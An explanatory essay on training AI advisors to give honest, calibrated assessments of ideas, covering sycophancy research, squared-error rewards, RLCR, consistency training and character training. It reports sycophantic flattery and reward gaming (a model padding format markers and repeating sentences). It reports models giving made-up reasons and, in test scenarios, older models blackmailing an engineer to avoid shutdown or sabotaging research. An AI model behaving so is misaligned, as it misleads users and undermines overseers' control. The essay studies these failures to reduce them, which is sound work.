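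Testers can avoid this by recording the advisor's verdict without showing it to the user, much as founders in the MIT study were not told of the mentors' interest. This suits only ideas with modest stakes, because it would be wrong to hide a warning that a product is dangerous or that someone could lose their home.

A hidden verdict tests the advisor's judgment but not whether its advice helps users. To test that, testers would have to give the advice to a randomly chosen half of the users and compare how the two halves fare, including those who dropped their ideas and did something else with the money.

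## Training models to give honest and calibrated assessments

A developer whose assistant flatters users can retrain it, but the right method depends on where the flattery comes from.

### Where the flattery comes from

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies. If they even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model can learn this bias, and the assistant may end up with a stronger form of it.

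*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of sycophancy in feedback. It tested five AI assistants on arguments, poems and math solutions. Their feedback was more positive when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies, so they weren't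 simply choosing flattery.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a truthful reply that only corrected the mistake. Truthful replies that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing ones, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Still, a bare "that won't work" would probably score poorly in this kind of training even when it was correct.

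Preference training is only one cause of sycophancy. Claude 2's feedback became more biased during this training, but the model was already somewhat sycophantic before it began. Two other forms of sycophancy decreased when the researchers used the reward model only to pick the best of several replies.

Later studies found a weaker preference for agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found that raters preferred replies with more emotional validation and more indirect language, but not replies that accepted the user's framing more readily. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three large sets of human ratings. In one, raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two sets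 were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest when the user was right.

The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on who does the rating. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap in favor of agreement was 23.4 points in public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 points in a set of ratings from people in five countries that was designed to capture diverse values.

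Even sensible ratings can train a model to agree too readily. If users are right in 80% of the training conversations, a model that can't tell when they are wrong will still earn approval 80% of the time by agreeing. It may then go on to agree with a founder whose plan is hopeless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting.

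AI raters can also encourage sycophancy. The same researchers had Claude write grading instructions for 20 admirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The instructions for "supportiveness", for example, rewarded replies that "validate" users' views. Small models trained with such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained with instructions that favored the opposite qualities. The difference was small, and 20 randomly chosen qualities had mixed effects.

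Some flattery depends on what the assistant knows about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Training that uses only anonymous questions could easily miss this problem.

### Why squared error rewards an honest probability

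One remedy is to stop rewarding what raters like and reward accurate probabilities instead. Suppose an advisor believes an idea has a chance p of succeeding and tells the user q. Its Brier loss will be (1 − q)² if the idea succeeds and q² if it fails, so the loss it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The advisor controls only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so it does best to state exactly what it believes.

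Squaring the error is essential. The table shows what happens when the advisor believes the clinic user has an 11% chance of raising a Series A round.

| Chance it states | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 11% | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| 20% | 0.106 | 0.266 |
| 40% | 0.182 | 0.422 |

Training the advisor on absolute error would teach it to assign zero probability of success to any idea with less than a 50% chance.

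The proof shows that an advisor expects to do best by reporting the probability it believes, even if that belief is inaccurate. If it believes 11% when the evidence supports 2%, it still expects to do best by saying 11%. Training can also make the belief more accurate, but only if the examples contain information the advisor can learn from.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and they subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

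Under this reward, a model does best on average by giving its best answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². A 60% answer therefore gets 0.36 on average, and a 30% answer gets 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence avoids any calibration penalty but gets a reward of 0.

The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it lacks this property because it penalizes confident mistakes without limit. If it replaced the squared error, an honest 60% answer would earn about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

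In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | AUC | Calibration gap | Gap on unfamiliar question sets |
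|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With ordinary training, the model scored 0.37, exactly what it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. RLCR's 0.21 is much better, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always reported 62% confidence would score about 0.24. So most of the improvement could have come from lowering the model's confidence across the board. The AUC of 0.69 shows that the RLCR model also learned, to some extent, to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

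On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. This matters for an advisor because new ideas are unfamiliar almost by definition. In a separate experiment on math, the researchers first trained the model on examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell sharply, perhaps because the added training overwrote some of what the model had learned earlier.

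*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. This could help in a long assessment, where the final number may not reflect doubts the model raised along the way.

### Training on questions that have been settled

The same reward works for forecasts. A developer can take a question whose answer is now known, give the model only the information available beforehand, and score the probability it states. Researchers have already trained language models specifically to forecast world events. The Product Hunt launches and their funding records could be used in the same way to train models to assess ideas.

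To adapt RLCR to judging feasibility, the developer should drop the reward for a right answer. For nearly every startup, the most likely answer to "Will it succeed?" is no, so this reward would favor answering "no", which is often bad advice when the user has little to lose by trying. The developer also has to fix the definition of success and the deadline in advance, because a model that could choose them would score best by forecasting something almost certain.

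Rare successes cause a more serious problem. An advisor that gives every Product Hunt launch the base rate of 0.78% has an expected Brier loss of 0.00774, and one that always predicts 0% has a loss of 0.00780. The difference is so small that training could easily produce a model that predicts 0% for every idea.

A developer could instead train on equal numbers of successes and failures, then adjust the model's estimates to the real base rate. If the model gives a launch an 80% chance in the balanced set, the odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by the real odds of success, 0.0078 / 0.9922, gives odds of about 0.031, or a 3% chance. The adjustment has to happen before the model replies, because the original 80% would badly mislead the user.

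Even then, the model learns only from ideas that somebody launched, so it gets little help in avoiding false dismissals.

### Learning which research ideas worked

Research ideas produce outcomes sooner than startups do. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas collected from public leaderboards in language technology. Each example gives a research goal and two methods with their results removed, and the model must predict which method scored higher. As in Wen and colleagues' study, an answer counts as correct only if it is right with the methods presented in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

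They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways. They trained one version on only the correct choices. Others learned to reason before choosing and received a reward when their choice was right. The table also shows two harder tests. One has 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The other has 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues collected for their own study.

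| Model | Language technology | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning on | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |
| Trained on choices only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to reason, DAPO | 71.35% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Trained to reason, Dr. GRPO | 71.35% | 49.1% | 67.5% |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO are similar algorithms for learning from rewards. In both cases, the researchers first showed the model a small set of explanations taken from papers.

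When the researchers skipped that step, the model stopped reasoning partway through training. The reward was 3 points for the right choice and up to 1 more for marking where the reasoning and the answer were. The model still collected the extra points because it kept writing the markers. After the researchers added a penalty for replies under 600 characters, it started repeating the same three or four sentences. It still chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

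The version that was shown the explanations and then trained with DAPO wrote coherent reasons. The Dr. GRPO version gradually shortened its reasoning and often gave superficial reasons, for example that one method was "more recent" although neither description had a date. Yet it did best on both transfer tests. A model can therefore choose accurately without giving useful explanations. Even the coherent reasons may not be the ones that determined the choice, because the reward depended only on the choice and the format.

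An advisor trained this way could correctly tell the clinic user that one version of her plan is better but give a made-up reason. She might then change the wrong part of the plan.

The transfer results are also less impressive than the main one. In other fields, the best trained model beat GPT-5 by only three points, which could easily be chance with 705 pairs. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, the score of 67.5% is well above the 51.4% for an untrained GPT-4.1 with a search tool, but their own trained system scored 77% in their test. Still, it is remarkable that such a small model can match GPT-5 outside the field it was trained on. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so a current model might do better.

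The 77.1% probably reflects some hindsight. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both the training set and the test set, but both sets cover the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method eventually succeeded and apply that to older ideas. An advisor has to judge new ideas without knowing which methods will later succeed. Most of the trained models also favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs.

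All these ideas had worked well enough for someone to publish a score, so training on them teaches a model to compare two workable methods, but not to recognize when neither will work or when a particular user can't afford to build the better one.

### Training a model not to give in

Developers who know the right answers can train a model against sycophancy using artificial conversations in which the user states an opinion and the reply sticks to the facts. Sharma and colleagues list this as a possible remedy. The examples must include enough users who are right, or the model may learn to disagree with everyone and reject good ideas.

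Measures of sycophancy can miss unwarranted criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a reply as a failure when it goes along with a claim it should challenge, but not when it attacks a correct claim. Their measure works well for its purpose, studying agreement, but if it were used as a training target, a model that challenged everything would get a perfect score.

Automated systems can now do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains models to reduce sycophancy and other failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reports a larger project in which teams of Claude agents invented training methods for ten problems, including giving in to a user's stated belief and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

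For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests at once. The overall score was zero if the score on any test didn't improve, which discouraged methods that worked on only one. The best methods for all ten problems also improved results on a test the agents never saw. When the agents worked on a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

The target model for sycophancy had about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although the methods also worked on somewhat larger models. The researchers rejected any method that made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. None of those checks would reveal that a model had started dismissing good ideas.

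In consistency training, the developer takes a plain question, adds something that shouldn't matter, such as "this is my idea and I love it", and trains the model to answer both versions alike. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answer. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind paper on this method by Alex Irpan and colleagues, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, whose title is its main conclusion.

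But consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose an advisor endorses a certain unsound idea 80% of the time when it is the user's, 60% when it is a stranger's and 30% when it is a rival's. Training the advisor to always answer as it does for a stranger would bring all three rates to 60%. This would remove the bias towards the user, but the advisor would still endorse the unsound idea more often than not, and twice as often as before when it is a rival's.

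The developer also has to choose carefully which factors should not affect the verdict. Whose idea it is shouldn't alone change the verdict, but the user's skills and savings should, because feasibility depends on them. New evidence should also change it, or the training will only teach the model to repeat its first answer.

### Teaching reasons and character

The methods so far train particular behaviors. Another approach is to teach a model why it should behave well and hope that this carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on more serious misbehavior than miscalibrated advice. In fictional scenarios, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

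Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, did just as well as the larger set of scenarios with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behavior. The quality of the replies was crucial. When Claude didn't revise each reply to fit its constitution, the rate of bad behavior was 19%.

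Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The best examples were advice to users, which is encouraging for this subject. A developer could write similar conversations about ideas, in which the assistant explains why it won't call a plan promising before anyone has tested demand. But resisting blackmail is quite different from resisting a hopeful founder, because a model that would never harm anyone might still tell white lies. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test feedback on ideas.

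Other evidence is less favorable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that one model behaved much the same in realistic conversations and tasks whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones.

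These findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI used different documents and a different model. It also remains hopeful about other versions of the method. Kutasov and colleagues, for their part, found many cases where training failed to generalize. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The successful examples show that broad effects are possible, but Lindsey's remark is a good reason not to expect them automatically in a new area such as feedback on inventions.

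Character training can also encourage flattery if the developer describes the character badly. In the experiment on admirable qualities, a judge following one set of grading instructions had to reward replies that treat the user as "the authority on their own situation". That may suit a conversation about grief, but a founder isn't the authority on whether clinics will buy her software.

Good character also can't replace knowledge. A completely honest assistant that knows nothing about small clinics can admit its ignorance, but its honesty won't improve its estimate of demand.

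### A reward that counts both mistakes

A developer could combine these methods, because each leaves out something that another covers. An assistant trained only to state accurate probabilities could tell the clinic user, "About 11%, but founders with your vision beat the odds every day, so go for it!" The probability would be accurate, but the advice would be terrible. An assistant trained only to avoid praise could tell her to abandon the idea entirely.

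One possible training loss, where lower is better, is

(q − y)² + w × V + (r − q)² + (q₁ − q₂)².

- q is the chance of success the assistant states, and y is 1 if the idea succeeded and 0 if it failed.
- V is 1 if the verdict is a false endorsement or a false dismissal, and 0 otherwise. The weight w can differ for the two mistakes.
- r is the chance of success that a separate reader, probably another model, infers from the reply after someone has deleted the number.
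- q₁ and q₂ are the chances the assistant states when the same idea is the user's and when it is a stranger's.

Here are three replies to the clinic user, assuming her real chance is 11%, w is 1 for both mistakes, and the assistant treats her and a stranger alike. The best advice is to ask for deposits before spending the $40,000. The reader's impressions are invented.

| Reply | Expected squared error | Wrong verdict | Mismatch between words and number | Total |
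|---|---|---|---|---|
| "11%, but go for it!" (reads like 70%) | 0.10 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.45 |
| "1%, so drop it." (reads like 1%) | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 1.11 |
| "11%, so ask for deposits first." (reads like 15%) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Squared error alone scores the flattering reply the same as the good one, and the harsh reply only slightly worse. Adding the verdict separates the good reply from both bad ones. The mismatch term penalizes warm language that suggests better odds than the stated number. It would also penalize a gloomy reply that gave a good idea a fair number, so it doesn't simply teach the assistant to be cold.

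If most of the ideas in the training set are unsound, an assistant penalized for its total number of mistakes may learn to reject everything. To prevent this, the developer should instead weight two error rates, the share of sound ideas the assistant rejects and the share of unsound ideas it accepts.

Parts of this approach have some support. Damani and colleagues showed that training with squared error can improve calibration, though on questions with known answers. Mule and colleagues trained a model on verdicts, but only verdicts on which of two ideas was better. Consistency training has been used against sycophancy in general, but not specifically for untested ideas. Neither the comparison between the words and the number nor the combination of these methods seems to have been tested, and nobody knows which weights would work best.

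An assistant would probably find ways to exploit this reward too. It could write prose so bland that the reader can infer nothing from it, or learn a confident style that misleads the reader, since AI judges are easily influenced by style. It could also learn to tell everyone to "run a cheap test first", since that verdict is rarely wrong, and give it even to someone with a perpetual motion machine or someone whose product already has paying customers. The training set should therefore include many ideas that deserve a firm no or an immediate yes.

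The developer should also keep some categories of ideas out of training and use them to test the assistant. An assistant trained on software startups and research proposals that also judges farm equipment well has probably learned something general about feasibility. If it does well only on startups and research, it may still flatter or needlessly discourage users with other kinds of ideas.
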